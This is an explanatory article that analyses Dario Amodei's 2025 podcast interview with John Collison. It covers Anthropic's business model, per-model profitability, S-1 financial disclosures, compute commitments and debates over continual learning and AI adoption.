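# Dario Amodei's 2025 conversation with John Collison on the Cheeky Pint podcast

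## What was the conversation, and how did Amodei describe Anthropic's business?

On 6 August 2025, the podcast Cheeky Pint published an hour-long interview with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The host, John Collison, co-founded the payments company Stripe and talks to founders and business leaders over a beer. The episode, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products*, was the show's fifth. ("AGI-pilled" is company slang for planning on the assumption that AI may soon match humans at most mental work.) Much of the interview was about Anthropic's business, particularly whether a company that sells access to AI models can keep its customers.

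Amodei studied physics and computational neuroscience and worked at Baidu and Google Brain before joining OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, where he was a vice president of research (Fortune, 2026). He left with colleagues who thought OpenAI gave too little attention to safety, including his sister Daniela. The siblings and five others founded Anthropic in 2021 (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). Daniela runs its operations, and Amodei told Collison that his own job was strategy. By August 2025, Anthropic's Claude models were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of more than $4 billion.

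That figure is run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that takes in $350 million in one month has a run rate of $4.2 billion, regardless of what it earned over the previous twelve months. Readers also need a few other terms to follow the conversation. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, expensive to create and within reach of only a few companies. Training is the computation that creates a model, and inference is the computation that runs it for users. Businesses usually reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send text to the model and get text back. They pay by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word.

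### A platform with products of its own

Amodei described Anthropic as a platform company first. He compared it to cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, which rent computing power to businesses that build their own services on it. Anthropic would supply Claude in the same way to companies as different as Intercom, which makes customer service software, and Benchling, which makes software for biologists.

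Anthropic also sold finished products, chiefly Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software. Amodei's first reason was that a company selling only through an API has no direct contact with end users, so it may not know what they want or where the next model should improve. Many models seem good at coding, he said, without being good in the way working programmers need. His second reason was that older, larger companies often find it hard to build on an API and want an app, or at least a kit. He did not intend to enter every industry. When Collison suggested a Claude for oil and gas exploration, Amodei answered that Anthropic had no such plan and that it put more into biomedicine than the immediate profit would justify.

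A drawback of this strategy is that Anthropic's own products compete with those of its customers. Collison named two such customers, the coding startups Cursor and Windsurf. *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, a report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic, found that annual spending on the AI labs' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. Spending on everyone else's coding products grew 2.9-fold, to $10 billion, which left the labs with about 70% of the category. Anthropic's core business was still charging by usage. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Herrera and Kahn (2026) used the company's S-1, the filing a company makes to the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, to report that roughly 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses paying for what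 they consumed.

### The commodity argument

Skeptics had told Amodei that an API business is not "sticky", or that models would become commodities, meaning interchangeable goods that compete on price until little profit is left. He jokingly asked in reply whether he becomes a commodity when he sits in a room with nine other people whose brains are much like his. He thought that models, like human workers, are not interchangeable and that each has its own personality. He compared training to baking, where one chef cannot exactly reproduce another's cake, even on request.

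Amodei also pointed to cloud providers, which he described as API businesses worth $100 billion in a market with high capital costs and few sellers. Anthropic buys from several of them, he said, and found them much less differentiated than AI models. Collison recalled that pundits used to dismiss cloud computing as a commodity, before Amazon reported its cloud results separately. Once it did, in 2015, the cloud turned out to be "one of the greatest businesses of all time". He concluded that a business can have competitors and price-conscious buyers without selling a commodity. Stripe is also an API business, and Collison had heard the same objection for years, so he was unlikely to press it.

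The cloud comparison proves less than Amodei wanted. If clouds are hard to tell apart but still very profitable, their profits don't come from differentiation. High capital costs and the small number of sellers may explain the profits. So may the work of moving a company's data and software from one cloud to another, which Amodei left out. Changing models usually takes far less work, and OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers one connection to hundreds of models, exists partly to make switching easy.

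Good evidence supports Amodei's view that AI models are differentiated. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, some of whom work for Microsoft or Amazon, studied the use of models on OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud. No model led across all kinds of task, and customers favored different models for different applications even when the models had similar test scores. New models in Anthropic's Sonnet family drew customers mainly from older Sonnet models and very few from rivals, which suggests that customers did not treat the models as interchangeable. Buyers also paid more for Anthropic's models. TechRadar's *Anthropic is the 'Apple of AI'* reported that in July 2026 Anthropic had 65.1% of the spending but only 30% of the tokens on a gateway run by the software company Vercel. Those shares imply a price per token about 4.4 times that of all the other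 labs combined.

Buyers respond more to price when choosing between hosts of the same model than when choosing between different models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter traffic, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But that compares models of different quality, and the better ones tend to cost more. Demirer and colleagues compared hosts selling the same model and found that a 10% price cut increased use by slightly more than 10%.

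Anthropic's problem is that a model quickly loses its advantage. The price of state-of-the-art ability from 2023 fell about a thousandfold by late 2025, and the leading model on OpenRouter typically kept its place for only a few months. Customers mostly stayed with suppliers that kept releasing better models. When Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed buyers in the summer of the interview, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier within the past year, and only 11% had changed supplier. According to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026), which draws on the filing, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models six months old or less. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the company's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 largely to a period when its models were weaker relative to its rivals'.

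Anthropic warned in the S-1 that it might have to cut token prices, and that many customers could reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. According to Herrera and Kahn, its remedy was to offer cheaper tokens to companies that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend and no right to cancel. A seller with securely differentiated products would have less need of such contracts. Amodei was right that models are not commodities, but Anthropic has to renew Claude's advantage several times a year.

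### How many companies, and which one leads

Amodei guessed that three to six companies could build frontier models and had the capital to keep doing so. He thought this group might be close to final, though the role of each company was not.

So far, spending has concentrated much as Amodei expected. Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took 69% of business spending on AI deployment in 2026, up from 50% a year earlier, and 95% of spending on APIs. Competing at the frontier has also become more expensive. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But the number of developers has grown below the frontier. Demirer and colleagues counted 43 model developers at the start of 2025 and 85 by December. Most of the newcomers gave their models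 away, while the number of developers selling closed models barely changed. Amodei's estimate therefore fits the frontier but would be badly wrong for the market as a whole.

He was more tentative about Anthropic's own rank. He did not know his rivals' revenues, but thought Anthropic probably had the largest share, though not necessarily half, of the API market and perhaps of AI for business generally. A week earlier, Menlo Ventures had published figures that supported his estimate, from a survey of 150 technical decision-makers. For its 2026 report, Menlo commissioned the polling firm Morning Consult to survey 400 American business decision-makers, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, so its figures need an independent check. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform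 make it primary*, provides two, one from Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and bill payments, and one from a survey by the technology site VentureBeat.

| Measure | Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI workloads | July 2025 | 32% | 25% | 20% | Menlo Ventures |
| Share of business API spending | September 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% | Menlo Ventures |
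| Share of US businesses paying, from Ramp's data | August 2026 | 43.8% | 39.8% | not given | Marshall |
| Share naming it their main platform for running AI agents | August 2026 | 11% | 33% | 24% | Marshall |

The last row is the weakest evidence of the four, although it looks like a refutation. It comes from a survey of 162 companies that chose to answer, and the survey's leader had changed from wave to wave, with Anthropic first in June and Microsoft in July. Ramp's data leave out large enterprises that manage their spending elsewhere. They support Menlo's ordering, but with a much narrower margin and a late change in the lead. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic first passed OpenAI in Ramp's count of business customers in April 2026. Amodei's guess about APIs was probably correct when he made it, but Anthropic's lead is not secure. In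 the week of 7 September 2026, spending on OpenAI's models on OpenRouter overtook spending on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024.

### Open-weight rivals

Collison raised another precedent, databases. The first successful ones were proprietary, and then free, open-source versions caught up. How would Anthropic keep its distance?

Amodei thought the analogy held only partly. AI developers release open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone may download and run. But nobody can read those numbers as a programmer reads source code, so outsiders cannot easily improve a model piece by piece. They can train it further on their own data, but Anthropic had begun to allow that through its own interfaces too. Running a free model also costs money, because someone has to host it and provide fast inference, "and then you're back to the margin". When a competitor released a new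 model, he said, Anthropic cared whether it was strong, and not much whether it was open.

He was right about the hosting. Li, He and colleagues (2026) note in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that companies often pay others to run open-weight models for them. The margin may differ, though, because more than 20 companies may host the same open model and undercut each other, while a closed model's developer decides who can sell it. Demirer and colleagues found that open models were about 90% cheaper than closed models of equal measured ability.

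Even at that discount, most of the money stayed with closed models. Menlo Ventures estimates that open models rose from 11% to 19% of business use in the year to September 2026 but drew only 4% of the spending. That supports Amodei's view that what matters is how strong a model is. But openness matters more than he allowed, because a strong open model both takes customers from closed models and lowers the price anyone can charge for the same ability. Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, told Axios that some open models were already as good "without the price tag". Cursor, one of the startups Collison had named as building on platforms like Anthropic's, has since built on a Chinese open-weight model, according to 观察者网. Only 10% of AI developers did this kind of further training in 2026, up from 6%.

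### Secrets and staff

A company's lead also depends on keeping its knowledge secret. Amodei had said elsewhere that some AI secrets worth $100 million are a few lines of code, and Collison asked how anyone protects them when the staff go home every evening. He pointed out that drug companies have patents and that the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies locks up its employees.

Amodei replied that simple ideas, such as a small change to the transformer (the network design behind language models), do not stay secret for long because rivals find them independently. As the field matures, he said, more of the value lies in knowing how to do things that are difficult or tedious to engineer. That knowledge is harder to leak because a team holds it collectively. Anthropic also compartmentalized its secrets as an intelligence agency would, telling people only what they needed to know.

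Outsiders cannot measure leaks directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Few companies reach the frontier, which fits Amodei's account, but the cost of training would also explain that. Even if know-how is hard to copy, it has not given any company a long lead. Demirer and colleagues also describe distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers. A rival can use this to copy some of what Claude does without learning how Anthropic built it.

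Amodei said retention was one of the most important protections and that Anthropic had the highest rate of all the AI companies, though he gave no figures. He argued that the real gap was wider than the raw one because every company loses some people it is content to lose, perhaps at a constant rate. As an invented example, if Anthropic lost 8% of its staff in a year and a rival lost 14%, and each was content to lose 4%, the unwanted losses would be 4% and 10%, a ratio of 2.5 instead of 1.75. The argument depends on that rate being the same at every company, which he did not show. He also said that many employees had turned down Meta's new superintelligence lab at a time of reported $100 million pay offers, and he credited their belief in the mission and in the value of Anthropic's shares.

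The founders, at least, have stayed together. When they started, almost everyone told Amodei that having seven co-founders would be a disaster, and people were even more doubtful when he gave them all equal stakes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists all seven as the initial members of the entity that will hold 50.1% of the vote on most stockholder matters. But founders with large holdings are probably the least likely to leave, so their staying is weak evidence about whether other employees will stay.

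## Can an AI company lose money while its models make money?

Anthropic expects to pay more for training each time it replaces Claude with a better model. That makes sense only if customers also pay more for the better model. Amodei told Collison that they did, and that revenue seemed to follow a curve much like the scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as computation, data and model size grow together. If Anthropic spends ten times as much on training, he said, the model might go from a smart undergraduate to a smart PhD student, and pharmaceutical companies would often say this was worth about ten times as much to them.

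### The revenue curve

Amodei's explanation relied on power laws. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a given factor always multiplies another by some fixed factor. He mentioned the usual explanation of the scaling laws, which is that language has a few very common patterns and many rare ones, and more training lets a model learn rarer ones. He suggested that companies have a similar structure, visible in their org charts, and that better models move up to more valuable work.

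This is a conjecture. Amodei gave no measurements of how much more customers pay for a given gain in ability. Anthropic's revenue doesn't isolate that effect, because it also grew as more companies adopted AI and as Anthropic released new products. Whether each model makes money also depends heavily on the exact slope of the curve. Suppose a first model earns twice its training cost, but each tenfold increase in training cost makes the next model earn only five times as much. The second model then only earns back its cost, and the third earns back half of its cost.

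Anthropic's revenue rose about as steeply as he described. The company had no product at the start of 2023, when Amodei told investors that it could probably reach $100 million in revenue in its first year. Some of them called this crazy and stopped talking to him. By his account, revenue reached $100 million that year and $1 billion the next, and it was past $4 billion halfway through 2025. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, $4 billion is 60% of the way from $1 billion to $10 billion. He said that growth might flatten once the business reached a certain size, or that companies like his might be the largest in the world within two or three years.

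Amodei called these figures revenue, but they fit run rates. StockAnalysis' *Anthropic, PBC (ANT) Financials Overview* gives booked revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* puts the run rate at about $87 million in January 2024, $1 billion at the end of that year and $9 billion at the end of 2025. Fast growth produces this kind of gap. If a company's run rate rises smoothly tenfold over a year, the revenue it books that year is about 39% of the final run rate. Final run rates of $100 million and $1 billion therefore imply booked revenue of $39 million and $390 million, close to the booked figures for 2023 and 2024. Amodei therefore overstated what Anthropic had earned in each year, but not how fast it was growing, since booked revenue rose 9.4-fold in 2024 and 11.9-fold in 2025.

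Anthropic booked another $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue will grow tenfold again if the company books $12.6 billion in the last quarter, less than it booked in the third. But growth has started to slow. The run rate rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in the five months to late May, and then to about $81 billion over the next five, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Anthropic bases that figure on 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions.

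### Each model as its own company

Collison said that outsiders mostly saw spending keep rising. Amodei replied with an example that treats each model as a separate company and compares its training cost with the revenue it later earns. In the example, each model costs ten times as much as the last and earns twice its cost in the year after it is trained.

| Year | Revenue from the previous year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result | Eventual profit on the model trained that year |
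|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0 | $100 million | −$100 million | $100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million | $1 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion | not yet known |

By the end of 2025, this company has lost $8.9 billion in total. But it spent $10 billion on a model that has not yet had time to earn anything, and its two earlier models made a combined profit of $1.1 billion.

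To generalize, let *r* be a model's revenue divided by its training cost, and let *g* be the factor by which training costs grow from one model to the next. A model makes a profit if *r* is more than 1. The company also has to pay for the next model, so it makes a profit only if *r* is more than *g*. If *r* is 2 and *g* is 10, each model brings in twice its training cost, but the company loses eight times the previous model's training cost each year.

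Amodei gave no figure for the cost of inference but assumed that the model would still be profitable after paying for it. With *r* at 2, that is true only if inference costs less than half of revenue. A model that costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run, and earns $2 billion, only breaks even.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a weaker claim in the same month. He told reporters that OpenAI was profitable on inference and would be very profitable if it didn't have to pay for training. Altman's claim could be true every year as long as customers paid more than it cost to serve them, even if no model ever earned back its training cost. Amodei's claim requires a model to earn back that cost as well.

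Amodei saw two ways for the losses to end. In one, training costs reach a limit and the industry settles into an equilibrium. If the company in his example spent another $10 billion on training in 2026, instead of $100 billion, and its 2025 model earned $20 billion, it would make $10 billion that year and recover all its earlier losses. In the other, the models stop improving, and the company has spent too much on training for little gain. Amodei described this as a one-time loss, after which the business would return to its previous scale. But each model in his example costs ten times as much as the last, so if the $10 billion model earned nothing, the loss would be about nine times the combined profit from the first two models.

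Collison took the example to mean that models pay for themselves in nine to twelve months, which would make them an easy investment to justify. Amodei, who had already called the example "cartoonish", declined to make any specific claims and said only that the business looked "very viable" model by model.

### Objections to counting this way

Azhar reported that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. A model that needed nine to twelve months to earn back its training cost would therefore have to earn part of it after most customers had moved on. Customers usually move to a newer model from the same supplier, which helps Anthropic. But it makes accounting for each model separately less convincing, because the new model's revenue includes customers who came for the old one, and Anthropic keeps them only by paying for the new model.

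Amodei compared the business to a drug company that develops one drug, then ten if the first succeeds, then a hundred, though he admitted that the drug industry's numbers don't work like that. The industries also differ because patents protect a successful drug from copies for years, while a rival may match a successful model within months and charge less. So far this has slowed Anthropic's growth without reversing it. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion.

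Some costs, such as researchers' salaries and failed experiments, don't belong to any particular model. Suppose the model in Amodei's example that cost $1 billion to train also needed $1 billion of such research. Its $2 billion of revenue would then only cover its costs, even if inference were free. Later models also benefit from this research, so it would be wrong to charge all of it to one model. The profit on any one model therefore depends on how the company chooses to divide its research costs.

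The most serious objection is that a frontier company has to keep training new models to stay in business. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) raised it with Amodei that February, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei had given him a new version of the example, in which a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run, and brings in $4 billion in revenue. The model makes a $2 billion profit, but the company loses $7 billion because it is also spending $10 billion on the next model. Patel replied that if the company stopped training new models, it would be profitable for a couple of months and then lose its margins, because it would no longer have the best model.

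Amodei agreed that companies have to keep training, but he didn't think the cost had to keep multiplying. He said the industry's computing power was growing about threefold a year, whereas he expected even an economy transformed by AI to grow by only 10% to 20% a year. So at some point companies would have to spend roughly the same on each new model as on the last. In the formula, *g* would fall to 1, and any company with profitable models would be profitable too.

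That answers the objection about rising costs, but the models would still have to make money. Patel argued that a company's margin depends on how much better its model is than the alternatives, so the company would have to keep improving its models forever. Amodei thought high entry costs would protect profits. He cited the Cournot equilibrium, in which a few companies each decide how much to produce and competition lowers their profits without eliminating them. Cloud computing has worked this way, as he had also told Collison. But he conceded that this protection could disappear if AI systems became able to build new models themselves.

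### Profit as a forecasting error

Amodei also gave Patel a different account of why AI companies make or lose money. A company must order computing power well before it knows what demand will be. He imagined one that spends $100 billion a year on computing power, half for training and half for running models for customers. Customers pay it $150 billion, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If demand is higher than expected, some computing power moves from research to serving customers and profit rises. If demand is lower, researchers get more computing power and profit falls. In this example, the company would lose money if revenue came in more than a third below the forecast.

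Patel asked why a company that believed in fast progress wouldn't spend far more than half on training. Amodei answered that the returns diminish. Raising the share from 50% to 70% would make the model only 1.4 times as large, and the company would probably do better to spend the extra $20 billion on serving customers or hiring engineers. So he didn't expect AI companies to pass a single turning point from loss to profit. Anthropic had told investors that it planned to be profitable from 2028, but he said it could be profitable in 2026 if revenue grew fast enough.

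Williams's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports that Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, earning $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion. The company had expected an operating profit of $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Revenue beat the forecast by about $655 million and profit by $415 million, so most of the unexpected revenue became profit, much as Amodei's account predicts.

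The next quarter fits his account less well. Revenue rose to $17 billion, but Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported the company's two main reasons from the November amendment to the S-1. It had bought $5 billion of computing power under short-term commitments, at much higher prices than under its multi-year contracts, and it had recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The expensive computing power matters more to Amodei's argument. In his example, the supply is fixed for the year, so a company that orders too little earns more. In practice, the company can buy more at short notice, and the higher price then reduces its profit.

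### What the accounts can test

The S-1 and its amendments gave the public its first detailed figures for the whole company. Amodei's claim was about individual models, so company totals can't test it directly. A proper test would need each model's training cost, revenue and inference cost, and a rule for dividing shared research costs among the models. A rough substitute is to compare each year's revenue with everything Anthropic spent on operations the year before.

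| Period | Revenue | Operating result | Revenue per dollar of the previous year's operating spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | −$551 million | not available |
| 2024 | $386 million | −$2.98 billion | $0.65 |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | −$8.06 billion | $1.36 |
| January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | −$1.26 billion | $2.63 |

The last column differs from Amodei's *r* because it counts salaries and other costs along with training, and because the revenue still has to pay for that year's inference. But the ratio has improved quickly. In 2024, Anthropic's revenue was less than the company had spent the year before. That doesn't prove that its early models lost money, since training was only part of the spending, but it gives little support to the idea that they doubled the money spent on them. In 2026, nine months of revenue came to more than two and a half times the previous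 year's spending.

Anthropic's 2025 operating loss of $8.06 billion almost exactly matches the $8 billion loss in Amodei's example, but this is a coincidence. In the example, the company's loss is four times its revenue in both 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's loss fell from 7.7 times revenue to 1.8 times because its spending grew 5.7-fold in 2024 and 3.8-fold in 2025, much less than the tenfold growth in the example. In *AI: Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, Parekh (2026) calculated that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026.

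The profit in that quarter is the best evidence for Amodei's view. If training costs were still rising, Anthropic was paying to train larger models than the ones it was selling, and its revenue covered that expense. By Amodei's reasoning, the models it was selling must then have earned more than their own, smaller training costs. But one quarter is limited evidence, and Anthropic did not make a profit in the next.

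The accounts also show much larger losses, including a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but these are a poor measure of the business. Parekh attributed $72.4 billion of that loss to notes that investors can convert into shares. The notes gained value as Anthropic did, and accounting rules count that gain as a loss for the company even though no cash leaves it. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same six months. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion since its founding and still had $131 billion of it.

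### Paying for computing power in advance

Most of Anthropic's risk now comes from spending it has promised but not yet made. By November 2026 it had agreed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and related infrastructure. According to EconoTimes, $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year after September 2026, and Anthropic expects the amount due to reach a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Most of the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. The same outlet's *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) noted that Anthropic's stated total excluded another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments.

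Anthropic can't easily cancel these contracts. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) examined seven deals worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic had to pay 70% of that amount whether or not it used the capacity. Its customers have made far smaller commitments to Anthropic. Kahn warned that Anthropic's own commitments would put heavy pressure on its margins if demand slowed.

The payments due in the first year equal 87% of October's run-rate revenue. After that, they average about $117 billion a year through 2030. If computing continued to cost 48 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need about $240 billion of revenue a year to support them, three times the October run rate. Williams also concluded that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He wrote that Anthropic could pay easily if its exponential growth continued, but might struggle if demand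 for Claude Code and its other products was close to saturation.

Losses from an overshoot could therefore last much longer than the one-time loss Amodei described to Collison. In his example, a company whose latest model fails can stop training and go back to its previous size. Anthropic would still owe money for data centers, in some cases for many years. It could use the spare capacity for research, but research brings in no revenue until it produces something customers want. When Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying even more computing power, Amodei said a company could go bankrupt if it bought enough for a huge rise in demand in 2027 and the demand came a year late. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover its computing commitments for about 20 months without any revenue.

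## What did Amodei expect AI to do, and how soon?

Anthropic can only pay for the computing power it has ordered if its models keep improving and customers keep finding uses for them. Amodei expected both. In the Cheeky Pint interview, he said he would bet on a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one, two or three years, meaning AI equal to a large population of top experts working at once. He expected most businesses to take longer to use what AI could already do.

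### Two ways of learning

Amodei thought models learn in the same two ways as children, who copy their parents and also try things for themselves. A developer first trains a language model on huge amounts of text, which Amodei called learning by imitation. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, or trial and error, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. DeepMind had used reinforcement learning years earlier in AlphaGo, the program that beat the world Go champion, and AI companies were now adding it to language models. Amodei said that "reasoning" models, which write out their working before they answer, were just language models trained with reinforcement learning.

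Collison asked whether this was how the industry had got past the "data wall", the point at which developers run out of text to train on. Amodei said he wouldn't assume there was a wall. Reinforcement learning eases a shortage of text because the model produces its own practice attempts, but it works best on tasks with checkable results. In February 2026, Amodei told Patel he was almost certain that AI would master such tasks, including coding. He was slightly less sure about planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, though he said skills from checkable tasks were already carrying over to other work.

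### Learning on the job

Two months before the interview, Patel (2025) had argued that models lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. He had spent more than 100 hours building AI tools for his podcast and rated the models five out of ten at simple jobs such as choosing clips from a transcript. A human editor who started at that level would improve, he argued, but a model lost what it had learned from his corrections when the session ended. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving written notes to the next, and said that nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

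Amodei replied that AI had overcome many supposed limits. Critics had said models could handle syntax but not meaning, then that they couldn't write coherently at length, and then that they couldn't reason. He also said models already learn a little from their context, the text they can take into account at once. Contexts might eventually reach 100 million tokens, and developers might train models specifically to learn from them, or update a model's weights (its numerical parameters) while someone is using it. He compared people who insist on a fundamental limit to the vitalists of the 19th century, who believed that living things contained a different kind of matter from everything else.

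The supposed limits that AI has already passed are weak evidence about continual learning. Amodei's list of them leaves out problems that are still unsolved, and a method that taught models to reason may not help them retain months of experience. The list is a good reason to distrust anyone who calls a limit permanent, but Patel hadn't done that. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a human by 2032, and he expected enormous changes once it did. The comparison with vitalism also doesn't fit Patel, who argued that methods were missing, not that human minds were special. It may explain why some people want a limit to exist, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Patel and Amodei mainly disagreed about timing, so Amodei's technical suggestions matter most.

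Each suggestion has a difficulty. Patel told Amodei in February that contexts had grown from 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but had not grown much since, and that models seemed to get worse when the context was very long. Amodei called this an engineering problem of training models on longer contexts and finding enough memory on the chips to run them. Updating the weights is risky because new training can overwrite what a network already knows, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, describes forgetting as "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, but he thinks language models represent only about a quarter of intelligence.

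Amodei also told Patel that AI might not need continual learning to become a country of geniuses. He said coding agents kept improving without it. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the codebase is a written memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei replied that an agent can read the whole codebase into its context and that way learn what might take a new employee six months. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel had also asked why AI companies were teaching models to use browsers and spreadsheets if models would soon learn those skills on their own. Amodei said the purpose was to make models more general. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model trained on a narrow range of writing, had not done well on other kinds of text, but GPT-2 did much better after training on a broad sample of the internet.

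According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning was probably an easier problem than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In February 2026, Amodei saw a good chance of one within a year or two. In August 2026, Patel still treated the problem as unsolved in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, with models writing notes for themselves between sessions.

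Notes do help, and *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that agents with fixed weights could learn from the feedback they received in ordinary work. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of 120 professional tasks, is the best measure of how much agents can learn this way. Each task has five levels, and later levels draw on what the agent learned or produced in earlier ones. An agent can keep notes and skills throughout, but it has to pass each level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and completed 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure.

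Those scores understate the system's performance, because every level after a failure also counts as failed. The percentages correspond to 286 levels passed and 28 tasks completed. The other 92 tasks each ended at one failed level, so the system passed 286 of the 378 levels it attempted, or 76%. The agent has to meet every requirement in a level, an average of about 27, so a failure may come from a careless slip rather than an inability to learn. The test used older models than the best ones available in December 2026. In a separate test by the research group Epoch AI, models play the same game ten times while taking notes. Epoch found that only Anthropic's newer Claude Fable models benefited significantly from keeping more of their history in context.

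Douglas's forecast expires in less than a month and will probably prove wrong, while Amodei's runs until early 2028. If Amodei is right, continual learning could also strengthen Anthropic's business. Collison expected personalized models to make customers less willing to switch, and Amodei agreed. Patel later wrote that changing models would then be like firing an employee who had spent months learning how the company works.

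### Why coding came first

Amodei saw a large overhang, or gap between what models could do and what people used them for. He said coding had grown fastest, mainly because programmers like trying new tools and are socially and technically close to the people who build AI. Chief executives often understood the technology too, but they ran companies of up to 100,000 people whose jobs were in banking, insurance or drug development. He advised large companies to have a small separate team build prototypes, then do the hard work of bringing them into the rest of the business.

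Amodei thought AI was best suited to work that was repetitive but slightly different each time. One example was customer service, where a department might get thousands of calls about the same ten problems. Another was a project with the drug company Novo Nordisk, in which Claude wrote clinical study reports, which set out the results of a trial. A report normally took about nine weeks. Claude drafted one in five minutes, and a person then spent a few days checking it. If the checking took three working days, the whole job became about 15 times faster, although the drafting became thousands of times faster.

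Amodei thought use could be 100 times larger even with the 2025 models. Anthropic's run-rate revenue had grown about twentyfold by October 2026, but customers had switched to better models by then, so nobody can say how much of that growth the 2025 models would have produced.

Patel, by contrast, wrote in 2025 that large companies were slow to adopt AI because models lacked important abilities, not because their managers were too conservative. In February he told Amodei that people used "diffusion", the gradual spread of a technology through the economy, as an excuse when a model couldn't do something. An AI can read all of a company's messages in minutes and share what it learns with every copy of itself. He argued that it should therefore be easier to bring into a company than a new employee, yet companies still paid people more than $50 trillion a year in wages.

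Amodei answered with the example of Claude Code. It is easy for any developer to set up, but large companies adopt it many months later than startups because they need approval from lawyers and security staff and have to explain the cost to several levels of management. Since the product is the same for everyone, this is good evidence that organizations cause some of the delay. But it accounts for a delay of months, and it doesn't show that models could take over whole jobs if companies moved faster.

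By late 2026, AI had spread widely, but most people used it lightly. A quarter of US businesses used AI, compared with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures cited in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In a Gallup survey from the third quarter, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before. Output per hour rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, at the low end of the range of growth rates for the past two years.

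Computing firms were ahead, as Amodei predicted, but Patel's account also predicts this, because code is easy to check and comes with its own written record. The profit and productivity figures show that the large gains Amodei described had not yet reached most of the economy. Even in coding, the gains came more slowly than the excitement suggested. Amodei estimated in February that coding models made AI developers' work 15% to 20% faster overall, up from about 5% six months earlier.

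### Tax returns and the country of geniuses

Collison asked when someone would first be able to forward all their financial documents to an AI and have it do their taxes, and said Patel's answer was 2028. Amodei expected it sooner, in 2026 or 2027. He thought the models of the time could already do it but would make too many mistakes, so they needed to get better at checking their own work.

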